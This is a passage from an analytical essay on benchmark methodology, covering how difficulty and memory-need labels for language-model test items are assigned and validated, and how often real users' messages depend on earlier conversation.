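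It is less clear why the higher levels are harder. The most common failure was a well-formed specification whose names didn't match those the checking program expected. Across all 1,300 specifications, the average length rises from 17 lines at the basic level to 209 at the advanced level, and longer specifications usually have more names to match. Telling the models the names raised their overall success rate from 10.0% to 18.7%. If it also narrowed the gap between levels, the levels would partly measure how many names a model has to guess.

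### What agreement between annotators can show

To check the levels, two people who know TLA+ independently relabelled a random sample of 50 specifications. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.8 out of 1. If the sample had the same mix of levels as the full collection, they agreed on about 44 of the 50.

High agreement shows that different people apply the labelling rules in the same way, but not that the rules pick out hard items. Two people who sorted the specifications by file name length would agree every time, yet we wouldn't expect their labels to predict failure. The annotators in *TLA+-Bench* were also close collaborators of the team that wrote the rules, which probably made agreement easier.

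Agreement between annotators still matters, because a label that people apply inconsistently can't predict anything well. IndiaFinBench has no measure of agreement on its levels. A second person answered 180 of its questions, which checks the reference answers but not the number of reasoning steps. The levels might have failed because counting steps is a bad rule, or because one person counted them unreliably.

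Bisharat and colleagues also replaced the hand labels with a measure that a program calculates from the features in each specification. The success rate again fell sharply, from 22% to 4%. As they point out, this isn't an independent measure of difficulty, because the hand labels and the calculated measure rely on the same kind of feature. But the result does rule out the possibility that the annotators' unstated hunches about what models find hard produced the drop. The main evidence for the levels is the comparison with the models' success rates, and Bisharat and colleagues present the agreement check only as a defence against arbitrary labels.

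### Hard for people and hard for models

Someone who marks an exam question as hard usually means it is hard for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of difficulty with the results of 21 models on a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the reading and mathematics sections of the SAT, an American college admission test. The human difficulties came from real students, including more than 300 medical students who had tried each medical question.

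The two kinds of difficulty were weakly related. The correlation was 0.13 for the medical exam, about 0.3 for both reading tests and 0.39 for mathematics.

Questions that were hard for students were often easy for models, but the reverse was rarely true. More than 90% of the models solved 70.4% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, compared with 75.6% of all medical questions, so difficulty for students made hardly any difference. It mattered more in mathematics, where the corresponding figures were 32.2% for the hardest questions and 54.6% overall. At most 1.3% of the questions in any test were easy for students but answered incorrectly by most models. On exams like these, a human "easy" label is much more reliable than a human "hard" label.

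The correlations probably understate how similar difficulty is for people and models. When nearly every model solves a question, as happened with three quarters of the medical exam, we can't tell whether it is slightly harder than other questions that nearly all models solve. The SAT's use of only three difficulty levels also limits how high a correlation can be. A fairer comparison would use weaker models, or questions hard enough that strong models fail many of them.

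A benchmark's author might instead ask a language model to rate the difficulty of each question. Li and colleagues tried this too, and gave the models the correct answers. The ratings' correlation with difficulty for students averaged 0.28, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached only 0.44. Li and colleagues write that the models' actual results matched human difficulty less well than the ratings did, but the averages in their tables are almost the same for both.

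The models were also bad at predicting their own failures. Between a question it got wrong and one it got right, a model rated the one it got wrong as harder only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 did best, at 67%. Ratings from a language model are therefore a poor substitute for running it on the questions.

The results in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) seem at first to contradict this. Lugoloobi and Russell recorded the internal activity of 60 models reading problems, and trained a simple formula to predict each problem's difficulty from it. For the best model, the predictions correlated at 0.88 with human difficulty on competition mathematics and at 0.81 on competitive programming. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose difficulty scores came from the results of other language models, the best correlation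 was only 0.58.

The two findings are compatible because a model can contain information about which problems people find hard and still solve those problems. Accurately predicting a difficulty label from a model's internal activity therefore doesn't show that the label predicts the model's failures.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty derived from models. This may be true, but the human scores are for competition problems and the model scores are for school problems, which may cover a narrower range of difficulty. That narrower range could also explain the result. Obtaining both kinds of score for the same problems would separate the two explanations.

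### Estimating difficulty from models' answers

Since human judgement is an unreliable guide to difficulty, an author could base the labels on models' results instead. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty together. In its simplest form, as in the linear logistic test model, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty.

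For example, suppose models of ability 0 fail item A half the time, and models of ability 2 fail item B half the time. The two failure rates are equal, but item A has a difficulty of 0 and item B a difficulty of 2, so a model of ability 0 would solve item B only 12% of the time.

Sun and colleagues use this method for 25 benchmarks instead of raw failure rates. In the simplest form of the theory, if every model answers every item equally often, the estimated difficulties rank the items exactly as raw failure rates do. The method is most useful when different models have tried different items, or when an author wants to add new items to an existing scale without rerunning every old model.

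Difficulty measured on models also depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability. If one model is good at arithmetic and bad at following conversations, and another is the reverse, no single ranking of items by difficulty will be right for both.

### Choosing the items that a model failed

Labels taken from models' results can also be circular, because they partly reflect which questions a model happened to fail. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 questions, it will fail about 30 of them in the first run. If an author labels those 30 "hard" and the same model tries them again, it will get about 21 right. Its score on the "hard" questions will have risen from 0% to about 70%, although neither the model nor the questions have changed.

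In general, if the model solves item i with probability p(i), the item enters the hard set with probability 1 − p(i). The expected score on a second attempt is therefore approximately

Σ p(i)(1 − p(i)) / Σ (1 − p(i)).

The false improvement is zero only if the model fails the same items in every run. More realistically, a model might always solve 60 of 100 questions, never solve 20, and solve the other 20 half the time. It would fail about 30 in the first run and then get about 5 of those right in the second, or 17%. The more its answers vary from run to run, the larger the false improvement.

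Yoa, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol*, describe a benchmark that selects questions in roughly this way. One model, the "teacher", writes a short text that contains a flaw, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest. Another, the "student", tries to find it. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version, and if the student fails, the question enters the benchmark. A third model checks that the questions are clear and fair.

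In one experiment, GPT-4o played all three roles. It later scored 72.4% on the finished questions, even though the procedure was designed to keep questions it had answered wrong. The other three models scored between 44% and 63% on the sets they had built for themselves.

Lucky second attempts can't explain all of GPT-4o's 72.4%. The procedure also keeps a question the student has solved if it reaches a limit on the number of attempts or the teacher can't produce an acceptable harder version, so some of the score must come from GPT-4o's ordinary skill at such questions. Publishing the number of questions that entered the benchmark after the student failed them, with a separate score for those questions, would show how much of the recovery was chance.

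Results from models that played no part in the selection are better evidence that the questions became harder. On the set that GPT-4o built, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 91.7% on the first versions to 72.9% on the final ones. Luck in GPT-4o's attempts can't explain that drop, but faulty questions could, since a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. The checking step should have removed many of the faulty questions.

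Selecting questions that the student model fails can also put that model at a disadvantage. LLaMA-3.3-70B ranked first of 12 models on the first versions of its own questions but fourth on the final versions. The other three student models kept roughly the same rank, so the evidence for this effect is mixed. DolphinBench has the opposite bias because it keeps only tasks that one of the competing models has completed with the relevant messages.

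Authors can avoid the false improvement by using one set of runs to choose the labels and a fresh set to report the results. They can also tune the settings that generate the items, then generate new items. *NOLLI*, for instance, sets its tiers by adjusting a puzzle generator, so a new puzzle made with the final settings isn't placed in a tier because of one unlucky answer.

The same problem can affect more careful estimates. To fill gaps in a benchmark's range of difficulty, Sun and colleagues had a model rewrite existing questions and kept the version whose estimated difficulty was closest to a target. Among up to 128 versions, some will look close by luck. The chosen questions were on average only 0.005 from the target on a scale from 0 to 1. If that average was calculated from the same answers used to choose the questions, it would probably be larger with new answers.

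### Measured labels go out of date

A difficulty label based on models' failures also becomes outdated as models improve. In the earlier example, a model of ability 0 solves the items of difficulty 0 and 2 in 50% and 12% of attempts, while a model of ability 4 solves them in 98% and 88%. The second item is still harder, but calling it "hard" would now be misleading. The gap has also shrunk from 38 points to 10, so detecting it would take many more items.

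A change in the order of item difficulty is a more serious problem. New training methods may help models with long calculations much more than with ambiguous wording, and then items that were equally hard for older models would not be equally hard for newer ones. Estimating the difficulties again with current models would reveal this, and keeping some older models in the sample would connect the new scale to the old one.

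Lugoloobi and Russell offer some indirect evidence that difficulty scores measured on models go out of date. They trained a small mathematics model, which raised its accuracy on a separate test from 64.7% to 76.2%, and repeated their analysis of its internal activity during training. Predictions of human difficulty from that activity stayed about as good or improved, while predictions of the difficulty scores measured on other models got worse in many parts of the network, by up to half. The evidence comes from one model and one training run, and the comparison again uses different mathematics datasets.

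A difficulty level set by construction stays the same, but the feature that defines it may make items hard at one time and not at another. Evidence that the level reflects difficulty therefore needs a date.

### Need depends on the model too

Models can also differ in whether they need help with an item. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, studied when models need a calculator or a search engine. Earlier work had usually given each question one label for all models, but Cheng and colleagues ran every question ten times on each model without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a model if the model failed at least once.

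They tested four small models on 4,000 arithmetic problems and 817 factual questions. The shares below are calculated from their published counts.

| Model | Arithmetic problems that need a tool | Factual questions that need a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52% | 27% |

Llama-3.2-3B needed a calculator for 2,085 of the arithmetic problems and Qwen3-8B for 578. At least 1,507 problems therefore required a calculator for Llama but not for Qwen, and no single label on those problems could be right for both models. The two models failed similar shares of the factual questions, but often different questions, so even a ranking from easy to hard with a separate cut-off for each model wouldn't fully describe which questions each model needs help with.

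The rule makes it very easy for a tool to count as "necessary". A model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, so many of these labels mean only that the model isn't perfectly reliable. A question that a model can solve half the time without help would almost always count as needing a tool under this rule, but usually wouldn't under DolphinBench's stricter two-run check. Failing without a tool also doesn't prove that the tool would help, because a search engine may return the same popular misconception that misled the model.

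Difficulty labels specific to each model are useful for judging whether a model uses tools at the right times. Qwen3-8B used the calculator on 1,526 problems that it could reliably solve alone, while Llama-3.2-3B didn't use it on 1,559 of the 2,085 problems where it needed to. If all models had shared one label per problem, many of these choices would have been scored incorrectly.

When a memory task depends on a private fact, even a more capable model must be given that fact. Morgan's preference for Blue Bottle, for example, appears only in Morgan's messages, so no model can know it without them. Arithmetic is different because the problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a better model can do without the calculator.

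The results from EnterpriseMem-Bench fit this distinction. Without memory, all five of its models failed more than 95% of the flagged questions, whereas the share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool varied from 14% to 52% across the four small models. The revenue figures in the Apple conversation are public, and a model might remember them from training, but it can learn which company the user means only from the conversation. The comparison is imperfect because the five models are all fairly strong and the other four are small, but a weaker model would have no better way to identify the company.

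When the history contains a public fact, whether a model needs the history to answer a question depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B could probably have answered some of the questions in the experiment by Poikarayil and colleagues without the history. Larger models might be able to answer more of them this way, and smaller models fewer. A "requires memory" label on such a question should include the model tested and the test date.

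Some cases fall in between, because a model can infer a private fact from other information. For example, a user may have mentioned living in Lisbon only in their history, but a request that mentions the local tram and prices in euros narrows down the possible cities. A stronger model would guess right more often. Authors can deal with this by marking each needed fact as private or public and testing the private ones on several capable models that don't have the history. If those models do no better than chance, the label probably doesn't depend on which model someone tests next.

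## How often people's own messages need the past

In EnterpriseMem-Bench, 78.57% of the questions depend on an earlier turn. Tummalapenta and Addanki acknowledge that this share follows from the benchmark's design and isn't a measurement. But they call the Apple conversation "representative rather than exceptional" without giving any data on how analysts talk to such systems. Conversations that weren't written to test memory can provide such data.

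### Conversations about databases

The closest match is *CoSQL* (Er, Yu and colleagues, 2019), a collection of human conversations about databases. In *Conversational Text-to-SQL*, Parthasarathi, Zeng and Hakkani-Tür (2023) read all 1,006 questions in CoSQL's development set and marked whether each one needed context from earlier turns. Of these, 294 (29%) did. The set includes 261 opening questions. If none of those needed context, 39% of the later questions did, compared with 100% in EnterpriseMem-Bench.

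Parthasarathi and colleagues don't explain their labelling rule or report how often two people applying it would agree. But Guo, Si and colleagues (2021) labelled the same set separately in *CHASE* and got 31.8%. One author classified each question and another checked it. The two teams may have disagreed about individual questions, but the total seems about right.

The conversations in CoSQL are only partly natural. Er and colleagues paid crowd workers to play the user and had computer science students write the queries. Each worker looked through a database, received a goal question as a guide, and had to ask at least three questions. Before starting, workers passed a quiz that covered how to ask interrelated questions. They earned $1.20 per conversation, plus $0.50 for asking more than four "interesting, interrelated questions". Reviewers later rejected about 6% of the conversations because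 they contained only repetitive, simple and unrelated questions, and reworded some of the rest.

Most of these rules encourage follow-ups, so people might ask fewer without them. But a crowd worker has no real interest in the answer, and an analyst with a problem to solve might pursue one subject for longer. The 29% is therefore a rough guide to what analysts do, but it is better than a figure the benchmark's author chose.

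The share also changes a great deal with the instructions that question writers receive.

| Collection | How the questions came about | Share that need context |
|---|---|---|
| CoSQL | Crowd workers chat with an expert, guided by a goal | 29–32% |
| SParC | Students first read descriptions of ways to link questions | 52.5% |
| CHASE-C | Software suggests a type of link for each follow-up | 71.2% |
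| EnterpriseMem-Bench | One author writes templates | 78.57% |

Follow-ups make up about three quarters of the questions in both CoSQL and CHASE-C, so conversation length doesn't explain the difference between them. Yu and colleagues showed the SParC students four kinds of link between questions to help them write questions that depend on context.

Guo and colleagues would object to treating CoSQL as the natural case. They call its low share of context-dependent questions a bias, citing earlier research which found that questions in database conversations usually depend on context. They designed CHASE-C to correct this. They may be right about some settings, but a dataset whose writers were prompted to link their questions can't show how often people do so unprompted. Logs from a working data assistant could settle that question.

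On CoSQL, the system that Parthasarathi and colleagues built did worse on questions that needed context, whereas models with memory did better on the flagged questions in EnterpriseMem-Bench. The CoSQL system received the earlier turns but returned the right result for only 52.4% of the questions that needed context, compared with 73.6% of the others. Context may not be the main cause of this gap, because the system used a much weaker language model and later questions in CoSQL tend to need more complicated queries. But the system also had to work out what the user meant from the conversation, without a list of the needed values.

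### Requests to general assistants

People talking to a general chatbot often ask it to try again. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classified users' messages in multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Initial requests made up 27% of the messages, new requests 40%, and requests for another attempt at an earlier request 31%. The requests for another attempt usually included feedback, and they make little sense without the earlier messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* quotes a WildChat follow-up that reads, "The second one is not working."

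Requests for another attempt make up 43% of follow-ups. If all of them need context, the share of follow-ups that depend on earlier messages is close to the 39% in CoSQL. The true share could be higher, because some new requests also rely on earlier ones.

The need for context looks more common when counted by conversation rather than by message. In CoSQL, fewer than a third of the questions depend on context, but Guo and colleagues found at least one such question in 66% of the conversations. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) looked for the separate parts of what each user was asking for. In 32.2% of the commercial conversations where it detected any parts, no single message contained all of them. The figure was 24.9% in PRISM, a research collection. An assistant without memory could therefore handle most messages and still fail a large share of its users.

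### Ten people and an AI companion

To find out how often people refer to something from weeks ago, Behnam and colleagues collected conversations between ten people and an AI companion, an app that chats with its users like a friend. Their dataset, RealCompanion, contains 27,218 messages over periods of 36 to 120 days. The users wrote 12,795 of them, for their own purposes, and all ten consented to the release.

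A five-stage procedure produces the labels. First, a language model reads a message and states what the message refers to and where that information would be. The second stage looks up the proposed source and drops it if the conversation doesn't support it. Fixed rules then assign the message to a category. Next, a model writes a reference reply from the remaining context, and a final check tests whether that context supports the reply. The table shows the result for a random sample of 1,169 messages.

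| What the message refers to | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something in the current thread | 1,009 | 86.3% |
| Nothing earlier | 120 | 10.3% |
| Something outside the current thread | 40 | 3.4% |

The 3.4% includes messages whose meaning was clear from the ten messages before them, perhaps because someone had just mentioned the old subject again. Excluding these messages leaves 15, or 1.3%.

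These rates use a much narrower definition of memory than EnterpriseMem-Bench, which counts even questions that depend only on the previous turn. By that definition, up to 89.7% of the companion messages would need memory. The true share may be lower, because a message can refer to the previous one and still be easy to answer alone. Across the whole benchmark, replies written with no context averaged 1.43 on a scale from 0 to 2, and replies written with the three preceding messages averaged 1.62. By RealCompanion's definition, hardly any question in EnterpriseMem-Bench would need memory, because its longest conversations have ten turns.

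The right definition depends on the system. Figures like CoSQL's 29% are useful to a company deciding whether to show its assistant the last few turns. The 3.4% is more relevant if the assistant already sees the recent conversation and the company is considering a separate store of old messages.

### How reliable the 3.4% is

The random sample took between 32 and 326 messages from each person, so the two heaviest users supplied at most 53% of it, although they account for 73% of all messages in the collection. Heavy users refer to the distant past more often, so the sample could make the need for memory look rarer than it is. But Behnam and colleagues also ran their procedure on 11,369 messages outside the sample and found that 3.2% needed the past. A more conservative rereading of those messages lowered the figure to 1.7%.

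The procedure could also be missing references. In the larger set, the first stage flagged 806 messages that seemed to refer outside the thread, and the second stage confirmed 422. A further search with looser criteria flagged 921 more, of which two were confirmed. Even if every rejected message did refer outside the thread, the rate would be only about 15%.

An independent model audited the labels, and Behnam and colleagues repaired or withdrew many items as a result. In a final check, 7 of the 1,533 reference replies were disputed. But the auditor found that 395 of the first stage's written explanations, or 25.8%, failed to justify where the model had located the information. Behnam and colleagues kept the labels because the second stage checks each source against the conversation and doesn't rely on those explanations.

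An audit of this kind can't correct for the fact that the procedure starts from what a message refers to, while people often benefit from memory without referring to anything. Morgan's request for "one small latte" in DolphinBench doesn't mention an earlier conversation, yet the agent needs an old message to choose the right café. A model that sees only the request and the recent thread has no evidence of this. The 3.4% therefore measures how often people refer to the distant past, and the share of replies that a good memory could improve may be considerably higher.

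When people do refer to something outside the thread, it tends to be far back. The nearest message needed for a reply was a median of 450 messages back, and the furthest was a median of 2,157. But these medians mostly reflect the two heaviest users, whose histories are very long and who supplied 336 of the 404 items. Seven of the ten histories contain fewer than 2,157 messages in total.

### What changes when need is rare

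At these rates, an average over all messages is a poor measure of memory. Taking the five most recent messages finds a needed one for 95.9% of the items that have recorded context, but for only 2.2% of the items that depend on something outside the thread. A keyword search finds one for 24.8% of those items.

The average gain from supplying context, 0.108, is misleading in the same way, because 96% of it came from messages that needed no memory. For the 167 items in the whole benchmark whose reference reply uses information from outside the thread, the gain was 0.455, about four times the average.

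When few messages need memory, it is also hard to decide when to search, for the same reason that labelling errors have a larger effect. Suppose a detector catches 80% of the messages that need memory and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| Collection | Messages that need memory | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealCompanion sample | 40 of 1,169 | 32 | 56 | 36% |
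| EnterpriseMem-Bench | 1,100 of 1,400 | 880 | 15 | 98% |

The same detector would look nearly perfect on the designed benchmark and would usually be wrong when it flagged a companion message.

The detectors that Behnam and colleagues tried were far worse than this. The researchers emphasise a score of 0.530, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, for a model that saw each message and the three before it. That score measures how well the model separated messages that need memory from messages that refer to nothing earlier. When it had to separate them from all other messages, the same model scored 0.601, or 0.715 on the strict reading, so it had some ability. But it caught only 6 of the 40 messages that need memory and raised 40 false alarms.

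Models also mentioned past details when replying to messages that referred to nothing earlier. They never did this without context, but when given ten messages from a keyword search, they did it in 60.8% of replies under the heading "retrieved memories" and 50.8% under "earlier messages from this chat". Across the three groups of messages tested, the rate was 10 to 14 points higher with the "memories" heading.

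Behnam and colleagues attribute this increase to the heading, but the order of the messages changed too. The "memories" version ranked them by relevance, while the other listed them by date. Testing both headings with the messages in the same order would separate the two effects. Mentioning a past detail also isn't always a mistake. Models mentioned one in 46.7% of these replies when they saw only the three preceding messages, so many of these mentions may simply continue the conversation.

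### How far the companion data generalise

Ten users of one app can't represent everyone who talks to AI systems. Three of the ten sent no message that needed anything outside the thread, or five on the strict reading. The app also affects what people write. The companion sent the first message on 217 of the 430 active days, and a user answering its question will naturally refer to the current thread. Someone managing a long project with an assistant might refer to old decisions much more often.

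Four of the five authors work for Quis Lab, and the conversations come from what they call an internal application. They present RealCompanion as an alternative to benchmarks in which nearly every item needs memory, so a low rate helps their case. They released the data and code, so others can check the labels, but they did not release the original wording. A model rewrote every message to protect users' privacy, and nobody has measured whether the rewriting removed hints that a message referred to the past.

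The exact rate could therefore be quite different elsewhere. The broader finding that most messages to this companion refer to nothing outside the current thread is much more reliable, because it holds in every version of the count.

### Why designed items are still useful

Random sampling is a poor way to study something that happens 3.4% of the time. With 40 items, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points, which is too wide to compare most memory systems. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 400 items, and finding those at random would mean labelling nearly 12,000 messages. Behnam and colleagues had to search the messages outside their sample for ones that needed memory. They added 364 of these to the benchmark but left them out when estimating how often the need arises.

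Writing items to need memory is an easier solution to the same problem, and it is sound as long as nobody treats the share of such items as a measure of how often users need memory. EnterpriseMem-Bench's 1,100 flagged questions can show how badly a system does without history. A company would have to weight the results by how often its own users need that history to predict the effect on a real assistant. With the invented gains used earlier, 60 points on items that need memory and 8 on the rest, the average gain would be 49 points at EnterpriseMem-Bench's share of items that need memory but only 23 at CoSQL's.

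This weighting assumes that designed items behave like natural ones, which they may not. Behnam and colleagues also wrote their own questions about the same ten histories. A simple keyword score separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well on this written set, at 0.696, but was close to chance on people's own messages, at 0.546. The researchers suggest that the questions they wrote share more words with the messages that answer them. A company could test the assumption by labelling 300 of its analysts' questions and comparing how much history helps on the ones that need context with how much it helps on the benchmark. Nearly 90 of the 300 would need context if the rate resembles CoSQL's.
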